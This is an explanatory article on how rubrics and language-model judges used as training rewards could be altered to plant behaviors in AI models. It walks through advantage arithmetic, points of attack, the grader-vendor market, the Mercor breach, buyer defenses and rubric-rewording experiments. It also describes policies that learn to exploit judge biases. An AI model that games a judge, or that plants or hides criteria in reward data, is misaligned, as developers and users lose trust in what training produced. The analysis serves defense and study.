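# Rubrics and model judges as a way to plant behaviors in AI models

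## How written criteria became reward code

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, usually with points attached to each criterion. Examiners have marked essays with rubrics for decades, and since 2025 developers of large language models have also used them in training. One language model, the judge, scores an answer against the rubric, and training adjusts another model so that its answers score higher. The grader consists of the rubric, the judge, the judge prompt (the judge's fixed scoring instructions) and the code that combines the scores.

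A model trained this way learns whatever earns points. If one line of the rubric gives credit for a correct dose and another for naming a certain brand of painkiller, the model does both more often, whether or not the developer wanted the brand named. Behavior implantation means deliberately using these rewards to train in a behavior that the model's developer did not ask for. This is a practical possibility because developers often buy graders from outside vendors. Whether implantation would work, and whether the buyer would notice, depends a good deal on the arithmetic that turns a written criterion into a change in the model, which is less intuitive than it looks.

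### Training by reward

A language model fresh from its initial training on text can continue a document but makes an unreliable assistant. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers train it further. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and writes several answers. A grader gives each answer a number, called the reward. An update then shifts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Nobody shows the policy an example of a good answer or explains why an answer did well, so the reward is its only source of information during this process about what its developer wants.

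In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can calculate that number. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, a compiler and test cases checked its code. Another reward covered format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

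Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a rash needs a doctor or how to word a letter of condolence, have no answer key. A program cannot grade the replies by comparing strings, because two good letters may not share a sentence, and a medical reply can name the right illness but omit a crucial warning. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and they warn that a policy can exploit a reward from a model more easily than one from fixed rules. They therefore used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks. The final stage of training DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and they used rewards learned from preferences only in the last 400, because they had found that longer exposure could lead the policy to exploit them.

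Those preference rewards were the standard tool for open-ended tasks before rubrics. People or a model compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer is preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of answers labeled better and worse, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. A judge with a rubric can supply the labels, so a bad criterion can also affect a policy trained with DPO.

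A learned reward model returns a number without a reason, which makes it hard to inspect. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this opacity as a main motive for the move to written criteria. They trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of plain-language principles, the same for every prompt, guided a model's feedback on answers. In 2025, researchers began to write a separate rubric for each prompt and use the resulting score as the reward.

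### Rubrics as Rewards

Much of the early material came from medicine. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Clinicians wrote its criteria, about 48,000 in all, each tied to a particular conversation. Its makers meant it as a test, but the same criteria can score a model's responses during training, and researchers soon used it that way. *Rubricon* (2026), for instance, split 1,704 HealthBench prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 for testing.

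In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, did the same thing at a larger scale and without needing physicians for most of the work. They assembled 20,166 medical prompts and 20,625 science prompts, each with a reference answer. They had two OpenAI models write the rubrics, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science, and both could see the reference answers. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall, and a question had 7.5 criteria on average.

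In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for applying the right formula and 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents. It earns 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's data accurately and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. It loses 1 point under a pitfall criterion if it doesn't mention the danger of correcting too fast. A judge can check each item separately, which is easier than deciding how good the answer is overall.

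The team turned the judgments into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides yes or no on every criterion, and the code computes

score = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) ÷ (total weight of all criteria).

Explicit aggregation divides the points earned by the points available, which normally gives a score between 0 and 1. For these runs, the team set the weights by label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, which were reworded positively so that avoiding the mistake earned the credit. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the code rescales, so nobody can see how the judge weighs the criteria. A checkable reward is a special case of explicit aggregation, with a single criterion that a program can verify.

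In either version, an English sentence now specifies what earns reward, as a line of code does in a mathematics checker. Shan and Shao call such rubrics "prompted specifications" and note that wording, formatting and the required form of output can all affect the score. Unlike code, the sentence has no exact meaning beyond how a particular judge interprets it.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their main baseline used a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The implicit rubric reward improved on it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. GPT-4o-mini graded HealthBench as well as the training, so part of that gain could reflect habits that this one model scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it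 has an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller. The lead also shrank when the baseline judge was given a reference answer. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

Some of the side experiments are more relevant to implantation than the headline result. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Rubrics written by a model that could see the reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians. This suggests that a developer loses little by letting a model write the criteria. The two training sets together hold about 305,000 criteria, so it would be hard to write them any other way, and few buyers will read them all.

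In another set of runs, removing all the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Only cutting the rubrics down to the essential criteria lowered it noticeably, to 34.9%. Since removing whole classes of criteria changed the benchmark score so little, the score probably would not reveal a single added criterion.

### What one point is worth

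A score of 0.91 does not by itself tell the training algorithm what to do, since 0.91 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, settles the matter by comparison. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm that uses less memory, and both DeepSeek-R1 and *Rubrics as Rewards* relied on it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

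advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage. The division puts every prompt on the same scale, but it also discards information about how large the original differences were.

Suppose a rubric has three legitimate criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and someone has planted a fourth worth 1 point. The policy writes eight answers that all meet the legitimate criteria, and one also happens to meet the planted criterion. That answer scores 11 out of 11, or 1.0, while the other seven score 10 out of 11, or 0.91. The difference looks negligible to a person reading the scores.

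Now call the difference between the two scores d. The group mean lies d/8 above the seven lower scores, so the odd answer stands 7d/8 above the mean. The standard deviation comes to d/√8. Dividing one by the other gives 7/√8, or about 2.47, and d has dropped out. Had the planted criterion been worth 10 points, the scores would have been 1.0 and 0.5, and the advantage would still have been 2.47. (The figure uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. Software that divides by eight gets 2.65, again for any weight.)

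Without the planted criterion, all eight answers in the group would have scored 1.0, and the policy would have learned nothing from them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) observes that a group with identical scores contributes no update, however high the scores are. Because the honest criteria give all eight answers the same score, they don't offset the extra point, and everything the policy learns from this prompt concerns the planted feature.

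Other researchers have found the same effect in work that doesn't involve an attacker. *GDPO* (2026) reports that a pair of answers with rewards 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with rewards 0 and 2. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains a recommendation model on the choices of up to 40 people, a single person's vote can produce the same advantage as a unanimous vote. The paper calls this a worst case, not a typical outcome, and the same is true of the tied group above.

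The effect shrinks quickly when the answers also vary on the honest criteria, because this variation increases the standard deviation and makes the planted point smaller relative to the overall spread of scores. The table shows some cases for the same rubric, again with eight answers, one of which has the planted feature.

| Group of eight answers | Score of the answer with the planted feature | Its advantage | Advantage of an equally good answer without the feature |
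|---|---|---|---|
| All meet the honest criteria; planted criterion worth 1 | 1.00 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| All meet the honest criteria; planted criterion worth 10 | 1.00 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| Four miss the 2-point criterion; planted criterion worth 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| Four miss the 5-point criterion; planted criterion worth 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Four miss the 5-point criterion, among them the answer with the planted feature | 0.55 | −0.63 | −1.03 |

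The gap between the last two columns is the effect of the planted feature alone. It falls from 2.83 in the tied group to 0.80 when half the answers miss the 2-point criterion, and to 0.35 when half miss the 5-point one. In the bottom row, the answer has the planted feature but lacks something important, so training still pushes it down, though less than equally weak answers without the feature. The planted criterion's weight matters again once scores on the other criteria vary. When four answers miss the 2-point criterion, a planted criterion worth 10 points would have raised the advantage from 1.50 to 2.40.

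Measurements in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) suggest that real groups don't often look like the tied one. With eight answers per prompt and rewards from rubric points, 5.8% of answer pairs tied on a medical dataset and 20.6% on a science dataset, compared with 75% (21 of 28 pairs) in the worked example. But an average can hide a minority of prompts on which nearly all answers tie, and successful training may add to that minority. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run close in size to the worked example, with groups of eight and about seven criteria per prompt. During that run, the number of answers with a perfect score on the validation prompts rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Once a policy reliably meets the honest criteria for a prompt, a planted criterion becomes the main remaining source of differences in its answers' scores.

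The amplification also depends on the choice of algorithm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular methods and finds that the important difference is how they treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it. The planted answer in the tied group would then get an advantage of 0.08 with a 1-point criterion and 0.44 with a 10-point one, so the written weight would affect the advantage. Some developers have another reason to drop the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that doing so improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, because the division scales tiny differences up to the same size as large ones. A milder option, which *OR Else* (2026) includes in its formula, is to set a floor under the standard deviation.

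*GDPO* instead normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them up. This makes sense when the developer wants all of those rewards. Applied to each criterion, it would give the planted feature its full 2.47, times its weight, even in groups where the honest criteria vary. Only a later rescaling across the whole batch would reduce that.

Written weights can mislead even without GRPO, because a judge detects some criteria more reliably than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between the average score a judge gives to answers that truly meet the criterion and the average it gives to those that do not. A criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain. With yes-or-no scores from one small judge, the average gain was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about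 0.37 across criteria. A judge can spot a particular phrase almost without error, for a gain near 1, but it is harder to judge whether an explanation is adequate. If the gain for adequate explanations is 0.4, a 2-point criterion for them has less influence than a 1-point criterion for the phrase. Someone who wanted a low-weight criterion to count for a lot would therefore choose something easy to detect.

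Training can begin to reinforce the planted behavior only when at least one answer in the group shows it. If the policy never produces the behavior, the size of its reward in the rubric makes no difference.

### Where a grader can be altered

The worked example put the planted criterion in the rubric, but there are other ways to interfere with a grader. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes a judge's output as the result of the model's weights, the samples it evaluates, and a context that may hold instructions, criteria and worked examples. Someone could interfere with a grader used in training through any of these three.

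One way to plant a behavior is to add a criterion to the rubric, or reword an existing one, so that the judge rewards something the buyer did not intend. Rubric injection is a convenient name for this, though usage is not settled. The altered text remains in the file in plain language, so anyone who looks can read it.

The judge also reads its prompt, any examples of good scoring, and the answer under evaluation. The policy writes that answer, so part of the judge's input comes from the model being trained to score highly.

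An attacker's remaining target is the judge's own weights. Tampered training data can produce a poisoned judge, which scores in the attacker's favor even when the rubric and instructions are sound. It may do so only when a particular word or pattern, the trigger, is present. Reading the rubric and instructions won't reveal the tampering. An attacker could also change the code that adds up the points, but that is ordinary software sabotage, and ordinary code review applies to it.

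### Implantation and reward hacking

Policies also pick up unwanted habits from graders that nobody has tampered with. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term for features the judge happens to favor, and noise. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. A judge that favors long answers is enough to cause it, and so is an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates cases where the judge credits a criterion the answer does not really meet from cases where the judging is sound but the rubric leaves out important failures.

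Reward hacking, as defined, requires no intent. It needs only a flaw and a policy under pressure to score well. In implantation, someone chooses a behavior and arranges for the grader to reward it. The update rule treats both the same way, so a 1-point criterion in the tied group earns 2.47 whether it was careless or malicious. An experiment in which a policy learns to exploit a judge's flaw shows that a judge can teach a policy unintended behavior, which matters for implantation too, but it doesn't show that anyone has used a judge this way on purpose. A strange habit in a finished model is also weak evidence of an attacker, since accidents often produce strange habits.

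Unlike a flaw that arises by accident, a planted criterion can target a feature chosen for the purpose. Someone planting one can pick a feature that the policy already produces occasionally, that the judge detects reliably, and that does not harm the rest of the answer. A developer is less likely to notice a feature that does no harm. In reward hacking, as Wang and colleagues define it, true quality stalls or drops, which a developer may notice by measuring quality independently. In the tied group, however, the answer with the planted feature also met every legitimate criterion. A policy that learned from it could keep getting better at medicine while acquiring the habit, and a developer whose quality measurements did not test for the habit would see only the improvement.

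## Who writes the graders and what they can change

Vendors usually sell graders together with the tasks they score, so a lab that buys the tasks also gets the vendor's definition of a good answer. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups that sell training tasks and at labs that use them. The usual product is a simulated workplace, called an environment, with a set of tasks to do in it. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, for example.

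### The market

Specialized startups make many of these environments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, names Fleet, Mechanize, Habitat and Bespoke Labs among others. Older data companies such as Surge, Turing, Handshake and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, now compete with the startups. Labs build environments too, and one founder told Barber and Denain that this had become much more common.

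A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so a lab can save a lot by accepting tasks that its competitors also use. A criterion planted in a shared task could reach several companies' models.

Mercor is the vendor with the most public documentation. It recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

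In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications for training AI agents and was already supplying frontier labs. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's network of more than 5 million experts writes the tasks and the verifiers that check whether an agent has completed them. Mercor can now supply the simulated software, the tasks and the graders.

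The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* reports that individual teams or researchers at AI labs often sign their own contracts with data startups, while at OpenAI a central data team manages the vendors. A central team can more easily apply the same checks to every delivery.

Some of the buyers are Chinese. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Forbes and another that the newsletter ChinaTalk published on November 11, 2026. ChinaTalk linked nine US companies to work for Chinese labs, but cautioned that its evidence varied and did not establish that all nine sold environments. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, but did not identify what was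 bought.

Forbes also reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms. That figure is uncertain because it came from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers data labeling in general, so nobody outside the industry knows how much of it pays for graders. The business may grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers.

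American critics of these sales mostly worry about helping Chinese models improve. Dagher (2026) complains in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that policymakers restrict chip exports but ignore data providers. Куликова's Russian report, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, describes attacks on Mercor by the founders of its rivals Micro1 and Scale AI. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company helps Chinese firms copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

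The same sales could also give a government a way to plant behaviors in another country's models. If a US company writes part of the reward for a Chinese model, a US agency that wanted the model to have a certain habit could approach that company, which is within its jurisdiction. A Chinese agency could do the same with a Chinese vendor that has American customers. This is a possible motive, but the reporting that EconoTimes relays is about sales, not sabotage.

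### Four possible authors of a bad grader

A vendor trying to plant a behavior can change more of the grader than anyone else outside the lab. It writes the rubric, and if it sells a complete grader, it also supplies the judge prompt and the scoring code. It can affect the judge's weights only by selling the judge itself or the data the buyer uses to train one.

The vendor can't see the training run. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to generate example solutions, the founder said that would be "pretty hard to answer." The vendor also may not know which judge will apply its rubric. It can partly get around both problems by choosing a common, easily detected feature.

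The main deterrent is the risk of losing customers. A company that earns 91% of its revenue from model makers would lose nearly everything if they stopped buying. But this only deters vendors who expect to be caught, and some suppliers evidently accept the risk for ordinary profit. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of the Chinese data trade, describes orders of 5 million yuan that pass through layers of subcontractors until the price per item is only 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of a delivery is carefully labeled and the rest is padding. Buyers permanently drop the vendors they catch doing this.

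A single contractor has much less reach and can usually change only the text of the tasks they write. They need to know almost nothing about the buyer, since a criterion works the same way whoever wrote it. Their difficulty is that they write only a small share of the tasks. Mercor has described a project in which specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen. If 100 people shared that work equally, each would write about 19 tasks, or 1% of the total. A contractor whose rubric became a template for others would have more influence.

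Vendors check contractors mainly for competence. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, describes Mercor's screening as a 20-minute video interview in which an AI agent tests a candidate's skills and expertise. Such an interview can catch someone posing as a physician, but it is a poor way to find out whether a real physician has other motives. Review of the finished work is a bigger obstacle for a contractor who wants to plant a behavior. The blogger ajing (2026), who pieced together public reports on Mercor's leaked data, describes an automatic first check, a human review of doubtful cases, a blind second evaluation and a process for disputes.

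A language model that drafts rubrics can slant them without anyone intending it. Two OpenAI models wrote the criteria for *Rubrics as Rewards*, and ajing reports that one of Apple's workspaces at Mercor had a table for automatic rubric generation. Hiring people to write the rubrics doesn't rule this out, because they may use a model themselves. One researcher at a newer lab asked Barber and Denain how a manager could make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs."

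A model that drafts rubrics and tends to give credit for recommending a specialist could write that preference into thousands of medical rubrics, for several vendors at once, without information about any buyer. It can change only the rubric text, unless it also serves as the judge. This counts as planting a behavior only if someone gave the model that preference on purpose. Human review is the best protection, since a reviewing model from the same family may have the same preference. According to ajing, Mercor's records show OpenAI models set up to grade the contractors' work.

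### The Mercor breach

The fourth possible author is an outsider who breaks into a vendor. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the tainted versions were available for only about 40 minutes but were designed to collect passwords and cloud keys from any computer that installed them.

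Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking with the company's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims.

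According to The Next Web, which drew on court filings and the hackers' claims, the stolen data consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the personal details of more than 40,000 people. By late April, workers had filed at least seven class actions. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) lists screenshots of workers' computers among the material allegedly exposed.

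It is less certain whether graders leaked. In ajing's account, the stolen files include 84 project workspaces, with tables for criteria, rubric versions and the settings used when calling a language model. These tables would cover much of what an attacker needs to understand a grader, but the account is a second-hand reconstruction by someone who did not examine the files. Soon after the breach, Kannegieter wrote in ChinaTalk (*Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*) that it was unclear how much annotated data or process information had got out. Meta took the possibility seriously enough to pause its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

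Nolan, The Next Web and Kannegieter all describe theft, and none reports that the intruders altered a rubric. But stolen credentials sometimes let intruders change files as well as copy them. An intruder with permission to edit could change whatever the vendor stores, including rubrics, judge prompts and possibly a judge's training data. They would first have to work out which project served which lab, and stolen records would help with that. The security firm Halborn (2026) similarly warns that knowledge of how OpenAI collects training data could help attackers poison it.

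Apart from ordinary security, version control is probably the best defense. According to ajing, one rubric had at least 12 dated copies made between August 2025 and January 2026. A vendor can find unauthorized edits by comparing each copy with the last. Without that comparison, an unauthorized edit to a rubric revised this often will look normal.

### Would the buyer's own checks stop it?

A lab can run its own judge, throw out unsuitable tasks and buy from many vendors. Each practice makes some attacks harder, and a skeptic could argue that together they keep any outsider from controlling the reward, so only a careless buyer is at risk. The table shows how each practice affects the three places where someone can alter a grader.

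| Buyer's practice | Rubric text | Judge prompt and other input | Judge weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running its own judge | Stays open | Closed if the buyer writes the prompt, except for the answers being scored | Closed if no outside data trained the judge |
| Filtering tasks by difficulty | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open |
| Mixing vendors | Weakened | Weakened if vendors supply their own prompts | Weakened if vendors supply their own judges |
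| Comparing benchmark scores with and without a vendor's data | Catches changes that hurt the score | Same | Same |
| Reading every criterion | Closed as far as readers can recognize a bad one | Stays open unless they read the prompt too | Stays open |

Running an in-house judge is the strongest of the three measures in the objection. It keeps out a vendor's poisoned judge, and it is cheap because a general-purpose model can do the job. But a judge that hasn't been tampered with will still apply a planted criterion just as it applies a legitimate one, so this measure doesn't protect the rubric text, which all four authors can change.

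Filtering tasks has mixed effects on planting. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of its attempts at a task, and one person suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Dropping easy tasks helps prevent planting because it removes many of the groups in which nearly all answers tie, where a planted point counts most. But some filters keep tasks whose scores vary. In the worked example, such a filter would discard the task if the rubric were clean, but keep it once the planted point changed one score.

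Using several vendors limits how often any one of them can reward a planted feature. If a vendor supplies 5% of the tasks, the other 95% give the feature no extra credit. But those tasks penalize it only if it conflicts with one of their criteria, so the policy may just learn it more slowly. Buying from ten vendors also gives less protection than it seems to if all ten draft their rubrics with the same language model or hire from the same pool of contractors.

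Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese data buyers have become stricter. They calculate the return on each purchase, run ablations (training with and without a vendor's data to see what it adds) and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. These checks are good at finding data that adds little, but they would miss a planted criterion that doesn't affect quality. Experimenters have also reworded rubrics so that they shift the judge's preferences but still pass validation. Still, an ablation produces two models that differ only in one vendor's data. If the lab compared their behavior as well as their scores, it would have a fair chance of finding a planted habit, wherever in the grader it came from.

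Labs also test for reward hacking, which the interviewees described as their most important quality concern. One of them said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved." Testing for this would catch a planted criterion weighted so heavily that bad answers score well, but not the one in the worked example, where the top-scoring answer did solve the task.

Reading the rubrics takes less work than the total number of criteria in a training set suggests, at least for a single order. The rubrics in ajing's account average about four criteria per task. At that rate, the 1,928 tasks in Mercor's Qwen project would contain about 7,700 criteria. Reading them at one a minute would take roughly 130 hours and cost about $12,000 at $95 an hour, which ajing gives as typical pay for Mercor's experts. The tasks would cost between $386,000 and $3.9 million at Barber and Denain's prices. A lab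 therefore saves very little money by not reading the rubrics it buys, though readers can still miss a bad criterion.

The objection is strong against a vendor that hopes to slip in a rigged judge, and against a lone contractor with 1% of the tasks. It is much weaker against a vendor or an intruder who makes small, harmless-looking edits to a large share of the rubrics.

### Whether anyone has done it

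None of these accounts documents a deliberately planted grader in a commercial pipeline. Barber and Denain's interviewees talked about models that cheat and environments that don't work properly. The articles on Huxiu describe fraud for money, and the reports about Mercor describe stolen data and disputed sales.

The lack of public reports is some evidence that vendors have not often planted behaviors that damaged models. If they had, the buyers who run ablations would probably have caught a few cases, and some of those would probably have become public too. This industry does not keep secrets very well, and the padding, the breach and the sales to China were all reported in the press in 2026.

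It is much weaker evidence about a planted habit that does no visible harm, because ordinary acceptance checks aren't designed to find one. A lab that noticed an odd habit could easily blame a sloppy contractor or a biased drafting model. Even a lab that suspected sabotage would have commercial reasons to drop the vendor quietly. Faults in graders can go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody is hiding them. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and Huxiu reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI checked had substantial problems.

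## Experiments that reword the rubric

Before using a new rubric in training, a developer will usually test it on a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. The rubric passes if the judge picks the known winner about as often as it did with the old one. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested whether this check protects against an editor acting in bad faith and found that it gave little protection. Their rewordings kept a judge's benchmark accuracy about level or raised it, but lowered its accuracy on other kinds of prompts by up to 27.9 percentage points.

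### What counts as drift

Preference drift is a shift in which answers a judge prefers, caused by rewording its rubric while its benchmark accuracy holds. Ding and colleagues define it with two sets of answer pairs. The developer checks the rubric on the benchmark, then uses it on the target, a different kind of data for which the developer has no labels. Agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that the reference labels mark as better. A rewording causes drift when it meets both of these conditions:

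benchmark agreement after the edit ≥ benchmark agreement before − ε

target agreement after the edit < target agreement before − τ

Here ε is a small tolerance and τ is a positive margin. The definition does not fix the size of τ, so a drop of one point could count as drift. The size of each drop therefore matters more than the number of cases that count.

The editor in the experiment could change only the text of the judge prompt. The judge's weights, the questions and the answers stayed the same. The editor could rewrite the whole prompt, including the scoring procedure and the advice on close calls, as long as it kept the slots for the question and answers and the form of the verdict. It had 2,000 labeled pairs from the benchmark and 2,000 from the target, half of each for the search and half for choosing the final version. Ding and colleagues measured the results on another 1,000 pairs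 from each, which the editor never saw.

The search started from 12 rewordings and ran for four rounds. In each round the judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B, applied every candidate to a sample of pairs. Candidates that did much worse than the original on the benchmark dropped out, and of the rest, those with the lowest target accuracy went forward. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, then revised them using a list of the judge's mistakes. The list included real mistakes from the benchmark, but its target "mistakes" were pairs that the judge had got right, with the labels reversed. At the end, the editor chose the candidate with the lowest target accuracy among those that at least matched the original on the benchmark.

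DeepSeek-V3 was told to improve the prompt but not that the labels were reversed. So someone can write a rubric in good faith and still cause drift. A dishonest supplier of labeled examples, such as a subcontractor, could lead an honest vendor to write a rubric that causes drift.

### How far the judge moved

Ding and colleagues ran the search on seven combinations of benchmark and target. For helpfulness, the benchmark was UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers, and the targets were three categories of prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. For harmlessness, the benchmarks and targets came from three safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy with the original and altered rubrics, where guessing would score 0.5.

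| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop on target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Arena, real-world questions | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | 9.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, creative writing | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Arena, problem solving | 0.728 → 0.730 | 0.615 → 0.576 | 3.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | 27.9 |
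| hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | 7.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | hh-rlhf | 0.695 → 0.703 | 0.673 → 0.641 | 3.2 |
| RMB | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.817 → 0.856 | 0.690 → 0.674 | 1.6 |

Benchmark accuracy rose in six of the seven cases, so a developer looking only at that number would have welcomed nearly every edit. The 27.9-point drop is an outlier, though. The median drop is 4.6 points, and when PKU-SafeRLHF and RMB swapped roles, the drop shrank to 1.6 points, which could be chance on 1,000 pairs. The damage an editor can do seems to depend heavily on how the two kinds of data differ. The judge wasn't very accurate on the real-world questions even before the edits.

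A vendor often doesn't know which judge will use its rubric, so it matters whether an altered rubric has the same effect on other judges. Ding and colleagues gave four of the altered rubrics, unchanged, to Google's Gemma-3-27B and to DeepSeek-V3. Target accuracy fell in all eight tests, by between 2.1 and 21.7 points. On RMB, it fell from 0.822 to 0.605 with Gemma and from 0.731 to 0.543 with DeepSeek-V3. The rubrics did less well on the benchmark check with these judges. In the test on real-world questions, benchmark accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Gemma and 1.5 with DeepSeek-V3, so a developer who accepted no loss on the benchmark would have rejected that rubric.

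They also repeated the search with a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, as the judge. Those rubrics lowered target accuracy in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, though in one case by only 1.1 points. The drift therefore comes mostly from the rubric's wording rather than a quirk of one judge.

### Whether a reader would notice

In a blind test, two language models and a group of people each compared the altered rubrics with the originals 30 times per setting, in random order, and chose the better one. The models consistently preferred the altered versions, and the people also favored them. Al Masoud and colleagues conclude that standard human review effectively cannot detect the attack.

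That claim is too strong. The reviewers had to pick the better evaluation framework, not look for a slant. For helpfulness, the original was a single paragraph from an older benchmark, and the altered versions were longer and better organized, which could explain the preference. One of the two models was DeepSeek-V3, which had written the altered text. With only 30 votes, a version would also need about 21 to show a preference that chance would rarely produce.

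Ding and colleagues describe the edits as preserving the criteria, but the altered rubric for real-world questions drops depth, creativity and level of detail, all of which the original helpfulness rubric included. It also treats unrequested additions as faults and favors the shorter answer in close calls. Someone comparing the two versions would easily see that the editor had replaced the whole document. They might still approve it, because favoring direct answers sounds like good practice.

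In one example, a user asks how a startup founder at a party might describe a business that helps other companies get noticed online. One answer gives a single introduction, and the other gives two with a note on the tone of such events. The reference label and the original rubric favor the answer with two introductions, while the altered rubric favors the answer with one. In a harmlessness example, a user asks, "Do you cheat when playing games?" The original rubric favors a denial that explains why cheating is unfair, while the altered rubric favors a bare denial because it treats less engagement with the question as safer.

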